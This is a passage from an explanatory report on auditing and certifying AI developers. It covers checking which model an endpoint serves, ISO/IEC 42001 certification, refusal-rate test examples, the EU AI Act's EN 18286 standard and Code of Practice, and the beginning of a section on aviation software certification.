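Here *M*\* is the model in the contract and *S* is whatever serves the request. Both produce varying answers, so *D* measures the distance between their distributions of answers, and ε is a small tolerance for harmless differences between machines. The other condition requires the charge *c* to equal the published price π for τ, the number of tokens (pieces of text) the service actually used.

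The review describes a 2024 audit that compared 31 online endpoints, run by nine companies, with the weights of four Llama models published by Meta. Eleven endpoints produced a different distribution of answers from the published weights. The cause might have been compression, a configuration error or deliberate substitution, but the result does not show which, and the 2024 figure does not describe the current market. The audit does show that a model's name on a price list is not enough to identify what the provider is running.

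Customers can run this kind of test themselves when a model's weights are public. They collect about ten answers per prompt from the service and from the original weights, then use a statistical test to judge whether both sets could come from the same source. The test detected a range of alterations with a median power of 77.4%, so it would miss a typical alteration in nearly a quarter of cases. A closed model has no public weights, so customers can only compare its current answers with earlier ones. This comparison may reveal that something has changed, but not whether the original was the advertised model. Customers also cannot use the test to check their bills. Some models generate hidden reasoning before they answer, often more than ten times as many tokens as the answer. Customers pay for these hidden tokens, but nobody outside the company can count them.

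Zhou and colleagues compared seven groups of frameworks and laws, including ISO/IEC 42001, the EU AI Act and NIST's framework for AI risk, against a set of security goals. None requires a company to let its customers check which model answered them or whether the token count on their bill is right. COBIT, ISO/IEC 27001 and SOC 2 were not among the seven, but they contain no such requirement either. Technical methods for checking, such as hardware that certifies what it is running or mathematical proofs that a particular model computed an answer, all need the cooperation of the company that runs the service. Proofs for large models are also still slow, with one method taking up to 15 minutes for a single proof on a model with 13 billion parameters.

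An auditor with access to the servers can check which model is running much more easily than a customer can. A cryptographic hash is a short code computed from a file, and in practice any change to the file changes the code. The auditor can compute the hash of the weights on a sample of servers and compare it with the hash of the version that the developer tested and approved. The result is yes or no, as with a password rule. The auditor would also have to check the settings that affect the output, such as numerical precision and the hidden instructions that accompany each request. A SOC 2 examination could include all this if the developer listed it among its controls, and the signed weights in the Cloud Security Alliance's guidelines would partly serve the same purpose. The customer would still have to trust the auditor, whose findings would cover only the servers within the scope. The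 endpoints in the 2024 audit ran Meta's models on other companies' machines, so an audit of Meta's own servers would not have found the differences.

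## ISO/IEC 42001: certifying how a developer manages AI

ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. It is the first international standard for managing AI, and it applies to any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI systems. Unlike ISO/IEC 27001, it requires a company to assess consequences for individuals and societies as well as for itself, so a developer has to consider what could happen if its model gave dangerous instructions.

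The Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/ISO/IEC 42001 : 2023* (2024) reproduces the international text unchanged. According to its introduction, using machine learning instead of "human-coded logic" changes how companies develop, justify and deploy their systems. The requirements are nevertheless about management. They set no minimum performance level for any model, and they let the company choose its methods for risk, life-cycle and data management.

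### Clauses 4 to 10

The requirements are in clauses 4 to 10, which have the same titles and much of the same wording as the clauses of ISO/IEC 27001. The right-hand column of the table gives examples of evidence from a developer.

| Clause | What the company must do | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 4 Context | Determine its role, the purpose of its AI systems and the scope of the management system | A scope document that names the models |
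| 5 Leadership | Adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities | A policy approved by the chief executive |
| 6 Planning | Set risk criteria and objectives, and define how to assess risks and impacts | The level above which a risk is unacceptable |
| 7 Support | Provide resources, competent staff and controlled documents | Training records of the staff who evaluate models |
| 8 Operation | Carry out the assessments at planned intervals and around significant changes | A risk assessment dated before a release |
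| 9 Performance evaluation | Monitor results, audit itself and review the system at the top | Minutes of the management review |
| 10 Improvement | Correct nonconformities and remove their causes | The record of a failed control and its repair |

Most of the AI-specific requirements are in clause 6. The risk assessment follows the same steps as under ISO/IEC 27001, and the company again sets its own criteria. The company must also carry out an AI system impact assessment, which examines how the system's deployment, intended use and foreseeable misuse could affect people and societies. The risk assessment must take these findings into account, so Manimbo and Sigman (2026) advise companies to do the impact assessment first in *AI Governance and ISO 42001 FAQs*. Both work for Schellman, which certifies companies under the standard.

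This procedure is easiest to follow for a system with one purpose. A company that sells software for screening job applications can list the people the software might harm and how. A language model helps people with homework, contracts, medical questions and programming, so its developer has to sort these uses into groups before assessing them. An auditor can check that the developer assessed every group on its list, but the standard provides no list to compare it with, so the auditor has to rely on their own knowledge of how people use such models to notice a missing group.

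Clause 6 also requires objectives for AI, which must be measurable "if practicable". A developer might write that its models should be safe and honest. A good auditor would expect the company to have a way to measure whether it is meeting that objective, or a reason for not having one.

### The Annex A controls and the Statement of Applicability

Annex A lists 38 controls, most of them a single sentence long, under nine headings: policies (3 controls), internal organisation (2), resources (5), impact assessment (4), the system life cycle (9), data (5), information for interested parties (4), use of AI systems (3), and relations with suppliers and customers (3).

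As under ISO/IEC 27001, the company chooses its controls and justifies the choice in a Statement of Applicability. It can also add its own controls. Annex B gives more specific advice on how to implement each control, but the company can modify this advice without justifying the changes in the Statement of Applicability. Almost all of the standard's guidance on testing AI systems is in Annex B.

The four controls on impact assessment require a developer to establish an assessment process, document the results, and assess effects on individuals and on society. Annex B suggests recording foreseeable misuse, predictable failures and the measures taken against them, and considering groups such as children and elderly people. It mentions election misinformation as a possible harm to society. If a developer gives its model a new ability, such as sending e-mail, an auditor can check whether the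 developer updated the assessment before releasing the ability to customers.

The data controls cover data management, acquisition, quality, provenance (the record of where data came from and what happened to it) and preparation. A developer that trains on web pages could record when it collected them, which filters it applied and what rights it has to use them, and an auditor could compare those records with the training pipeline. The company sets its own standard for data quality. In the earlier example of a home address on an old web page, an auditor could confirm that the developer removed duplicates, which makes memorisation less likely, but none of the five controls requires the developer to test the finished model for memorised data.

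The life-cycle controls cover a system's objectives, written requirements, design, testing, deployment, monitoring, user documentation and event logs. According to the guidance on monitoring, a system's performance can change even after it has stopped learning, because its inputs change. The company must monitor its systems between audits, which partly addresses Mökander and colleagues' objection to snapshot audits, but it does this monitoring itself and chooses what to measure.

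### From scoping to surveillance

A developer that wants a certificate first defines the scope. According to Manimbo and Sigman, the scope states the company's role, such as producer, provider or user of AI, and names the AI systems it covers. The company then writes its policies, assesses risks and impacts, implements the controls and audits itself. Some companies also pay for a readiness assessment, which identifies gaps before the formal audit.

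That audit has two stages. *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process* (Tamura, 2025) describes them from a Schellman auditor's point of view. In Stage 1, which typically takes one or two days, the auditors read the scope, policies, assessment methods and Statement of Applicability to see whether the company has designed a management system that could meet the standard. They report any areas of concern, which the company can correct before Stage 2, usually 4 to 12 weeks later. If the gap exceeds six months, the company may have to repeat Stage 1.

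In Stage 2, the auditors examine whether the management system works in practice. This takes three to nine days or more according to Tamura, and one to three weeks according to Schellman's *ISO 42001* (2025), depending on the scope. The auditors interview staff, observe processes and sample records. The general rules for certifying management systems require these three methods and permit others, but they do not require the auditors to test a model.

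The *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist from India's National Accreditation Board for Certification Bodies (NABCB), sets out rules for organisations that want to issue ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. If the auditors find a major nonconformity, the company must correct it and the certification body must verify the correction before issuing the certificate. For a minor nonconformity, an acceptable plan to correct it is enough. The people who decide on the certificate must not have carried out the audit.

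The certificate lasts three years. In each of the first two years, the auditors return for a surveillance audit. According to Tamura, this takes about a third as long as the initial audit, or two to five days and sometimes more. The auditors review internal audits, complaints, changes and earlier nonconformities, and often check only a sample of the Annex A controls. A full recertification audit takes place before the certificate expires.

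Developers release models more often than auditors visit. A certified company must promptly tell its certification body about matters that may affect the management system. The examples in the rules include changes in ownership, key staff, sites and scope, but not new models. A developer could therefore release four models between two visits and keep its certificate, even though no outside auditor had looked at the tests of any of them. At the next visit, the auditors might include one of the four in their sample.

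### Who certifies, and who checks the certifiers

ISO writes standards but does not certify anyone. Private certification bodies do the audits, and accreditation bodies assess whether those bodies are competent and impartial. In the United States, the ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB) accredits Schellman, the certifier for Anthropic and IBM. BSI (2026), the British standards body, announced in March that ANAB and the British and Dutch accreditation bodies had accredited it. Since January 2026, a single organisation, Global Accreditation Cooperation, has managed the agreements by which accreditation bodies recognise one another's work (ANAB, *Global Accreditation Cooperation*).

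To accredit a certification body, assessors review its procedures and its auditors' competence, and watch it conduct an audit. According to Schellman, they repeat the process every year. A certificate without accreditation lacks this check. Schellman reports that one organisation claimed to be the first certified under ISO/IEC 42001 before the final draft of the standard was released.

At first, certification bodies audited AI management systems under general rules for all management systems, including those for environmental management and food safety. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, added requirements for bodies that certify AI management systems (ISO, 2025). Among other things, it forbids them to outsource the audits or to advise their certification clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk.

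ISO/IEC 42006 also sets minimum experience for auditors. Each needs four years of practical work in information technology or data protection, one year of work related to AI systems, 24 hours of training and some supervised audits. The team as a whole must understand the technologies in scope, including machine learning, and can bring in technical experts. During a transition period of up to two years after 2025, a lead auditor can count three ISO/IEC 27001 audits in place of three under ISO/IEC 42001. An auditor with only a year of AI work can follow a developer's test report but may not recognise that the test was too easy.

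Before the audit, the company must tell the certification body about any relevant information it will not show, such as source code or raw data. The certification body then decides whether it can do an adequate audit without that information, and must refuse to start if it cannot. A developer that treats its most sensitive safety tests as trade secrets would have to settle with its auditors in advance whether the audit can go ahead without them.

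### Two developers test their models' refusals

Control A.6.2.4 requires a company to define and document how it verifies and validates its AI system, and to specify criteria for using those measures. Verification means checking a system against its requirements, and validation means checking that it suits its intended use. Annex B suggests documenting the test methods, the choice of test data, the acceptable error rates and the release criteria, but it does not suggest an error rate for any kind of system. The company should then evaluate the system against its criteria and, if the system falls short, reconsider its use or deal with the deficiency.

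Suppose two developers apply this control to their models' refusals of dangerous requests. Developer A hires specialists to write 2,000 requests, including translations and long conversations that approach the subject gradually. Developer B's staff write 200 direct requests in English.

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Pass mark, set before the test | 99% refused | 90% refused |
| Refusals | 1,988 of 2,000 (99.4%) | 186 of 200 (93%) |
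| Decision | Release, signed by the responsible manager | Release, signed by the responsible manager |
| Audit finding | Conformity | Conformity |

In both cases the auditor asks for the test procedure, confirms that the company set the pass mark before seeing the result, checks that the company released the same version it tested, and looks for the signature. Both companies have done what their documents require. If the test results held in real use, Developer A's model would answer about 6,000 of every million dangerous requests, and Developer B's would answer about 70,000. The true difference is probably larger, since Developer B tested with easier requests.

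Developer B's model may not meet the company's own pass mark, despite its test result. If the 200 requests were a random sample, the true failure rate could be as high as about 11% at 95% confidence, above the company's limit of 10%. Developer A's failure rate could be as high as just under 1%, which is within its limit. The standard does not require a margin for sampling error, although an auditor who understands statistics might ask why Developer B has none.

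The auditor would report a nonconformity if a developer had included the control but set no criteria, had skipped the test its procedure prescribes, or had released a failing model without the decision its own rules require. Suppose Developer A's model had refused only 98.5% of the requests, and a manager had released it anyway to meet a deadline. Developer A would receive a nonconformity even though its model performed better on a harder test than Developer B's did. A demanding target therefore exposes a company to a risk that a less ambitious competitor avoids, and gives its managers a reason to write a lower number into the procedure.

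An auditor has some grounds to challenge a low pass mark. ISO/IEC 42006 requires the audit to establish that the company has identified the necessary controls from its risk assessment. If Developer B's impact assessment describes help with weapons as a potentially catastrophic misuse, the auditor can ask how the company concluded that a 10% failure rate was acceptable. The auditor can also object that 200 direct requests in English do not represent the way people use the product. But if Developer B has a documented argument, for instance that a separate filter catches most of the remaining cases, and the responsible managers have accepted the remaining risk, the standard contains no figure that the auditor could use to overrule them.

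Under NABCB's checklist, auditors must use Stage 2 partly to check that the company follows its own rules and targets. This is often enough for access rights or approvals, because most companies have similar policies on them and a reader can guess what they contain. Policies on refusals differ much more, so a customer would need to see a description of the test, the pass mark and the result, none of which the certificate contains.

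### What the developers had certified

Anthropic (2025) announced its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, issued by Schellman, in January 2025, half a year before ISO/IEC 42006 came out. The announcement mentions policies for ethical and secure development, transparency measures, assigned responsibilities, and testing to verify that "systems behave as intended". Under the standard, the intended behavior is what Anthropic has documented. The announcement doesn't name any model or product covered by the certificate and refers readers to the certificate itself in the company's online Trust Center.

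On its security and privacy page, OpenAI describes an ISO/IEC 42001 management system that covers its consumer and business products and models, with the company in the role of AI producer. This is the broadest scope that any of these companies describes. The entry appears under "Our accreditations", but its wording differs from the ISO/IEC 27001 entry, where OpenAI writes that it maintains certifications. ISO/IEC 42001 is missing from both OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), which lists the frameworks covering each product, and the list of certifications in its *Trust Portal*. The Center for European Policy Analysis, however, counts OpenAI among the certified companies. A customer should ask OpenAI for the certificate, since a company can operate a management system without having it certified.

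IBM's scope is easier to identify. *IBM becomes first major open-source AI model developer to earn ISO 42001*, by Gauthier and Leist, describes it as the management system for the Granite language models, which anyone can download. Schellman completed the process in less than three months and found no nonconformities. This reflects well on IBM's management, but the number of nonconformities depends partly on what IBM's procedures require, as with Developers A and B.

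Microsoft's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 overview* lists Microsoft 365 Copilot and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, both built on language models, as covered by its certificate. The certificate therefore concerns how Microsoft manages an application, and customers cannot infer from it how the underlying model was trained or tested by its developer. Customers who want certification for their own use of Copilot can rely on Microsoft's certificate for the part Microsoft manages, but they need an assessor for the part they manage themselves. Enterprise AI World's *Microsoft’s Azure AI Foundry Models and Security Copilot Achieve ISO/IEC 42001 Certification* reports certification for two more Microsoft services, the first of which offers customers a catalogue of models.

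CEPA reports that Google and Amazon Web Services (AWS) hold certificates covering parts of their AI operations. A customer can ask the certification body which parts are covered. Under the general rules, the body must normally disclose the status and scope of any certificate on request, although the certified company can have some details withheld in exceptional cases, for example for security. The certificate must identify the version of the Statement of Applicability it is based on. A careful customer would ask for that document too, because it shows which controls the company left out.

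### What a certificate is worth

The strongest reason to certify developers is that certification requires them to make somebody responsible. If an update makes a model less likely to refuse dangerous requests, a certified developer must deal with the consequences, look for the cause, check whether other models have the same fault, and review whether the correction worked. Without assigned roles, each team may assume that another is doing this. But the standard does not require the person who accepts a risk to be independent of the team that wants to release the product, so the responsible manager may have a bonus that depends on the launch date.

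Certification also leaves a written record of risk decisions. A company that has to write down why it accepts a 10% failure rate may notice that its reasons are poor, and after an accident, investigators can find out who knew what. The public sees little of this because the certification body must keep what it learns confidential and the company decides which impact assessment results to share.

ISO/IEC 42001 gives customers a common credential, so they don't have to send every supplier a different questionnaire. CEPA calls it "AI's first global trust mark", and according to Schellman, Microsoft requires the certificate from some suppliers whose AI uses carry high risk. A credential that many companies recognise is useful even if it covers only basic matters. But CEPA points out that small companies may struggle to pay for consultants and auditors. Those that sell high-risk AI systems in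 Europe may also need to follow a separate European standard written for the AI Act.

The main objection is that people read a certificate about management as a certificate about a model. IBM's announcement, for example, correctly describes the certificate as covering a management system, but it also quotes an IBM vice-president, David Cox, who calls Granite "the first open model family to meet that bar". The standard sets no requirements for models themselves. CEPA notes that certification does not guarantee that ChatGPT's answers are accurate, that nobody can misuse Claude, or that Gemini is free from bias.

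ISO/IEC 42006 already requires each certificate to state that it does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services. Certified companies must agree not to suggest that the certification body has certified a product, and the body must act against misleading claims. These rules are clear, but most customers see the press release and never open the certificate. Certification bodies could do more to stop customers from mistaking the certificate for product approval, since they can take part in the publicity. IBM's announcement, for example, includes praise from Schellman's chief executive.

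Evidence about how a developer manages AI stays useful for longer than evidence about a particular model. A test of a model's refusals loses much of its value when the developer replaces the model. If auditors have established that a developer tests every release, records the results and delays releases that fail, customers have some reason to expect it to do the same with the next model. The strength of that reason depends on the tests and the pass marks.

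Accreditation bodies have also noticed the lack of detail. The Standards Council of Canada used a draft of ISO/IEC 42006 to accredit its first certification body for ISO/IEC 42001. IAF (2025), the association of accreditation bodies that has since become part of Global Accreditation Cooperation, reported as one lesson that ISO/IEC 42001 is "intentionally general". For higher-risk uses, IAF recommends adding schemes with testable criteria and sampling rules, as forestry and food safety already do. McIntosh and colleagues had reached a similar view from the standard's text alone. AIUC-1, with its quarterly tests, is an attempt at such a scheme for AI agents. A comparable scheme for developers would have to specify what kinds of dangerous requests to test, how many, and what failure rate is too high.

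### The NIST AI Risk Management Framework

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework overlaps with much of ISO/IEC 42001 and is free to use. It groups desirable outcomes under four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Adoption is voluntary, and there is no official certificate. A company that says it follows the framework may have had an outside review, or may only have read the document and agreed with it.

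A comparison published by NIST matches the outcomes in its AI Risk Management Framework with clauses in the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001. For example, one outcome under the framework's govern function is that the company has procedures to determine how much risk management it needs, based on its risk tolerance. The comparison matches this with the clauses on risk criteria, assessment and treatment. It matches another outcome, regular monitoring and review of the risk management process, with the assessments that the standard requires during operation.

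A developer can use the NIST framework to design its risk management and then seek certification under ISO/IEC 42001, or it can ask an auditor to audit it against the framework's outcomes. Switching to the NIST framework would not solve the pass mark problem, because it also lets the company decide how much risk to tolerate. Developer B could follow the framework and keep its 90% target, and without an audit nobody outside the company would know whether it had run the test.

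## The European quality-management standard and the code of practice for general-purpose models

ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST's framework are voluntary, and both let developers decide how much risk to accept. The European Union's AI Act takes part of that decision away from them. It makes quality management a legal duty for providers of high-risk AI systems, such as hiring software, and a new European standard, EN 18286, sets out detailed requirements for meeting that duty. A separate chapter of the Act covers general-purpose models, which include large language models. These models have no such standard yet, and the European Commission refers their developers to a code of practice instead.

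### Quality as meeting requirements

In quality management, quality is the degree to which the inherent characteristics of an object fulfil requirements, according to the ISO definition reproduced in ERA's *Quality*, a glossary entry from the EU's railway agency. This differs from the everyday sense of excellence. If two makers promise that their kettles boil a litre in four minutes, a cheap kettle that does so has quality in this sense, and an expensive one that takes five minutes does not.

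ISO 9001 is the main standard built on this idea. According to ANSI's *ISO 9001:2026*, more than a million organisations in 189 countries use it, and the 2026 edition keeps the core framework of the 2015 edition. CEN's *Quality management systems* (2015) reproduces the 2015 text, and EN 18286's drafters matched their clauses to that text. The product requirements come from the company, its customers and the law, and ISO 9001 governs how the company makes sure it meets them.

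| What ISO 9001 requires | A kettle | A language model |
|---|---|---|
| Determine the design inputs, which must be complete and unambiguous | Boils a litre in four minutes, then switches off | Answers helpfully, refuses dangerous requests |
| Verify that the design meets the inputs | Time it and check the switch | Test it on a sample of requests |
| Validate the product for its intended use | Try it in ordinary kitchens | Try it in some of its many uses |
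| Release it only after the planned checks, and record who authorised this | A test report and a signature | A test report and a signature |

An auditor can treat the last row the same way for both products. The first row is harder because "dangerous" is a matter of judgement. Even if the developer settles a thousand borderline cases in writing, such as a chemistry student's question about explosives, users will bring new ones. An auditor who applied the words "complete and unambiguous" strictly would have to report a nonconformity against every developer of a language model, while a loose reading would allow almost any policy document.

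When a company cannot fully verify a product after making it, ISO 9001 requires it to validate the production process and to repeat the validation periodically. Sterile bandages are a typical example, because opening a packet to test it ruins the bandage. The manufacturer therefore establishes that holding a certain temperature for a certain time kills the bacteria, then monitors both for every batch.

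Training resembles this kind of process because a developer can't check every answer its model will give. But the bandage manufacturer runs the same process thousands of times, and biologists know what heat does to bacteria. A developer may train a large model only once, then change the data, the size of the network and the rewards for the next one. So if one training run produces a model that refuses dangerous requests, that is weaker evidence about the next run than a steriliser's validation is about the next batch.

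The rules on measuring equipment apply better to model developers. Where measurements need to be traceable, a company must calibrate its instruments against recognised standards or, if none exist, record what it used instead. If it discovers that an instrument was unfit, it must work out whether earlier results are still valid. A developer's instruments are its sets of test questions. If its engineers found in June that the questions from a safety test had been in the training data since January, they would have to check whether the results were still valid for every model that passed the test in those months. An auditor could ask for evidence that they had done so.

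When quality is defined as conformity and the requirement is a rate, a model can meet the requirement and still give a dangerous answer. ISO 9001 requires a company to deal with products that fail their requirements, even after delivery, for example by correcting them or withdrawing them from sale. A kettle that does not switch off is defective. Developer A, in the earlier example, required its model to refuse 99% of dangerous requests and measured 99.4%. If the model then explains to a user how to make a poison, the product still conforms, so the company has to decide for itself whether that one answer is serious enough to act on.

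### EN 18286 and the duty it serves

CEN and CENELEC, the two committees that issue most European standards, adopted EN 18286 on 12 July 2026, according to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert. Its full title is "Artificial intelligence – Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes". It supports Article 17 of the Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality-management system. The Act's term "provider" covers companies that sell hiring tools as well as companies that train models. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes high-risk systems as those that could do significant harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, such as systems used in critical infrastructure, hiring and law enforcement.

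CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), in its October 2025 draft, keeps ISO's idea of quality as meeting requirements but takes those requirements from the Act. It defines quality as "compliance with all of the regulatory requirements" of the Act that apply to providers. A hiring tool therefore has quality if it meets those requirements, and how well it picks employees matters only as far as the Act requires.

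This is also the main difference from ISO/IEC 42001, under which a company sets its own objectives and can leave out controls if it justifies the omission. In a comparison presented shortly before publication, BSI (2026) found that neither ISO 9001 nor ISO/IEC 42001 provides the compliance strategy that Article 17 requires. That strategy must include a plan for conformity assessment, the procedure by which a provider shows that its system meets the law. BSI also noted that the structure of EN 18286 follows Article 17, whereas ISO's management standards share a general structure. BSI earns money from certification and training, so it has a financial interest in the differences, but they are easy to confirm from the draft.

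Under the draft standard, a company that sells software for ranking job applicants would begin by determining which legal requirements apply to the product and how to comply with them. The draft also has sections on design, verification and validation, data management, suppliers, and changes to the system. After the sale, the company must monitor the product on the market and report serious incidents. An annex describes how to consult people, in this case including the applicants, about effects on their fundamental rights.

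An auditor can compare these documents with the text of the Act. If the company has no procedure for reporting serious incidents, its managers cannot use their own risk assessment to justify the gap. The draft does allow for the size of the provider, and a company that already runs a quality system under another law, as makers of medical devices do, can add the new requirements to that system.

CEPA expects that companies will probably adopt both ISO/IEC 42001 and the European standard, because the ISO certificate is known worldwide and the European standard has legal effect in the EU.

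### Presumption of conformity and the new dates

That legal effect is called a presumption of conformity. CEN and CENELEC write a standard at the Commission's request, and the Commission may then publish a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, which makes it a harmonised standard. Under the Act, a provider who follows the standard is presumed to comply with the legal requirements it covers, so the provider does not need to work out and defend its own method. An authority can still rebut the presumption by showing that a particular provider broke the law.

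The Commission recognised EN 18286 on 14 October 2026 by publishing its reference in Implementing Decision 2026/2274, according to Digital Policy Alert. The resulting presumption of conformity covers only quality management. The other standards for high-risk systems, on matters such as risk management, cybersecurity and logging, were still in development that month, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated on 21 October 2026. The maker of the ranking software can therefore rely on a harmonised standard for quality management, but not yet for cybersecurity.

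The Commission requested the standards in May 2023 with a deadline of April 2025, then extended it to August 2025, but the committees missed both dates. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, cites the delay as one reason complying with the Act had become more burdensome than expected. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, and postponed the duties for high-risk systems. Under the original timetable, every rule in the Act would have applied by 2 August 2027.

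| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | The chapter on general-purpose models, at first without fines for their providers |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules; enforcement begins |
| 2 December 2026 | New bans that the Omnibus added |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk systems in the areas of use that the Act lists |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in products that other EU safety laws cover |

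The standard therefore has full recognition more than a year before anyone has to fulfil the duty behind it, and companies can use the time to build their systems. Because the details of compliance depend so much on these committees, it matters who can see their work. In November 2026, the European Ombudsman, the EU's watchdog for maladministration, called on the Commission to make the process more open (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

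### A model without an intended purpose

EN 18286 changes rather little for a company that trains general-purpose models and sells no high-risk systems, although CEN-CENELEC wrote in its announcement that "This standard changes everything." According to the European Parliament's briefing, the Act regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities, and Article 17, which the standard supports, belongs to the rules for high-risk systems.

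Much of quality management depends on an intended purpose. If the maker of the ranking software says it is for filling office jobs but has tested it only on applications for engineering posts, an auditor can object.

The developer of the underlying model has made no such statement. A manager might paste ten job applications into a chat window and ask for the best three. The model then does much the same task as the ranking software, but its developer may have no test of that task to show an auditor, and no quality-management rule would let the auditor identify that particular test as missing.

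One solution is to leave the matter to the companies that build products. ISO 9001 requires a company to control what it buys by setting criteria for suppliers and checking that their work does not harm the final product. The draft of EN 18286 also has a section on the supply chain. The maker of the ranking software could demand test results from the developer and a warning before each update, but a small firm has little power to insist on this with one of the world's largest technology companies. It can test the rankings itself, but it cannot inspect the training data or fix the weights.

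The Omnibus also contains a rule that applies whatever purpose a provider declares for its system. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of real people without their consent. The ban covers systems built to do this. According to the recitals, the explanatory passages at the start of the law, it also covers systems that lack reasonable and adequate safeguards and for which such output is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome". These can include general image generators.

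The recitals list refusal training as a safeguard, along with cleaning the training data, filtering output and detecting abuse. The safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such output or sufficiently reduce its likelihood, taking account of foreseeable attempts to get around them. The law therefore directly covers behaviour that a model learns in training. A provider can hardly demonstrate a reduction without testing the system, so a signed procedure would be poor evidence on its own. The recitals do not specify how large a reduction is sufficient, but the law specifies which behaviour the provider must test, which neither ISO 9001 nor ISO/IEC 42001 does.

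### What the Code of Practice asks for

By October 2026 the Commission had not requested any standard for general-purpose models. It points developers instead to the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which it presents as a practical tool comparable to harmonised standards. According to the European Parliament's briefing, however, only harmonised standards can give a presumption of conformity. A developer can show the authorities that it follows the Code, but they do not have to presume that it complies with the Act. The authorities have been able to enforce the Act itself since 2 August 2026.

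For the largest models, the Code deals with systemic risk, which roughly means harm on a scale that could affect a whole society. It calls for these models' developers to provide a safety framework, model reports and outside evaluation, with exceptions, and it includes a test for "similarly safe" models. Comparing models is a sensible response to the lack of a defined purpose, because a model can be assessed against another even if nobody can write down in advance everything it should do.

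Showing that two models are equally safe takes more testing than one might expect. Suppose a developer gives an old and a new model 1,000 dangerous requests each, drawn at random, and each refuses 994. The results look identical. Yet the 95% margin of error for the difference between two failure rates *p* is about

1.96 × √(2*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

With *p* = 0.006 and *n* = 1,000, this margin is 0.7 percentage points, so the new model could fail more than twice as often as the old one. Narrowing it to 0.1 points would take about 46,000 requests per model. The comparison also covers only the kinds of request in the test. If the new model can also send e-mail and run programs, equal scores on written answers do not measure those new abilities.

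The Code is more specific about the organisation. European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report of October 2026, interprets the commitment on who inside a company manages systemic risk. The developer must allocate four responsibilities and describe the allocation in its safety framework:

- risk oversight
- risk ownership
- risk support and monitoring
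- risk assurance

A developer might give oversight to a committee of the board, ownership to the executive in charge of the model, support and monitoring to a central risk team, and assurance to its internal auditors. It must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, access to information and computing power. It must promote a healthy risk culture, in which these people take a reasoned and balanced approach to risk.

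The report concentrates on the four responsibilities because they needed clarification most. It examines the commitment's wording, purpose and surrounding law, and compares it with good practice in other safety-critical industries. It ends with priorities for developers and a detailed checklist. The checklist will be useful to auditors, who might otherwise disagree on whether a given organisation chart is good enough.

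### Who answers for a release

The two European approaches are easiest to compare by who is accountable for the decision to release a product, for example when it is due on Monday and one of the planned safety tests is still unfinished on Friday.

In the ISO 9001 tradition, a company must complete its planned checks before releasing a product, unless a relevant authority and, where applicable, the customer approve an exception. The company must keep evidence that the product met its acceptance criteria and a record that identifies who authorised the release. EN 18286 builds on this tradition. Its draft has sections on the roles, responsibilities and authorities of staff, on resources, and on verification and validation. According to its introduction, a system must comply with the law when it goes on the market. For the ranking software, an auditor would look for the unfinished test in the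 plan, then for the name of the person who authorised the release without it, and could check whether the test concerned something the Act requires.

Under the Code, an auditor would start from the safety framework and find out who held each of the four responsibilities on that Friday. If the executive who owned the risk also provided the assurance, nobody at the company would have been in a position to contradict the decision. An auditor can see this overlap because the Code separates ownership from assurance. ISO/IEC 42001 also requires a company to assign roles, but it has no comparable list that an auditor could use to identify a missing role.

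The auditor could also check the provision on computing power. Safety tests of a large model run on the same scarce chips as training and customer traffic, so the auditor could use the data centre's logs to compare the hours of computing that the safety team requested with the hours it received. If a test was unfinished because the team had waited two weeks for chips, the managers who allocated the chips are at fault, and the auditor could not have learned this from a signature on the release form.

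Risk culture is much harder to audit. The auditor can read minutes, interview staff in confidence and look for cases in which someone delayed a release and kept their job. If a company has never delayed a release, the auditor may be unable to tell from its records whether the models were good enough not to need a delay or employees were afraid to ask for one.

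## Aviation software certification: checking requirements when the system has learned its behaviour

European law lets developers of language models set most of their own technical targets, but aviation regulators give manufacturers much less freedom. Regulators decide how rare a dangerous failure must be, and a manufacturer must show that an aircraft's software meets written requirements before the aircraft carries passengers. Manufacturers usually do this by following DO-178C, a standard that the American body RTCA published in 2011 and that its European counterpart, EUROCAE, issues as ED-12C.

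Developers of language models are not required to follow DO-178C, but it is the most demanding version of the approach Shaw describes, in which engineers can link every piece of code to a requirement. Since 2019, aviation engineers have also been developing a companion standard for software that learns from data, so they have had to work out which parts of the method still apply.

### From severity to source code

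Before anyone writes software, safety engineers list the functions of the aircraft and work out what would happen if each one failed or acted at the wrong moment. The worst outcome determines the level of the software, which determines how many objectives the manufacturer has to meet.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | What the tests must exercise in the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, normally the loss of the aircraft | 71 | Every condition within every decision |
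| B | Hazardous, such as fatal injuries to a few people | 69 | Every outcome of every decision |
| C | Major, such as a much heavier workload for the crew | 62 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | No set amount |
| E | None | 0 | No set amount |

Ground spoilers, for example, are panels that rise from the wings after touchdown, which removes lift and presses the wheels onto the runway so that the brakes grip. If they all rose just after take-off, the aircraft could crash, so the software that controls them belongs at level A.

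A system requirement might be that the spoilers deploy after touchdown and never in flight. Software engineers turn this into high-level requirements, which state what the program must do, such as the conditions for sending the deploy command. Low-level requirements add the sensors, thresholds and timing, in enough detail for a programmer to write the code without further information.

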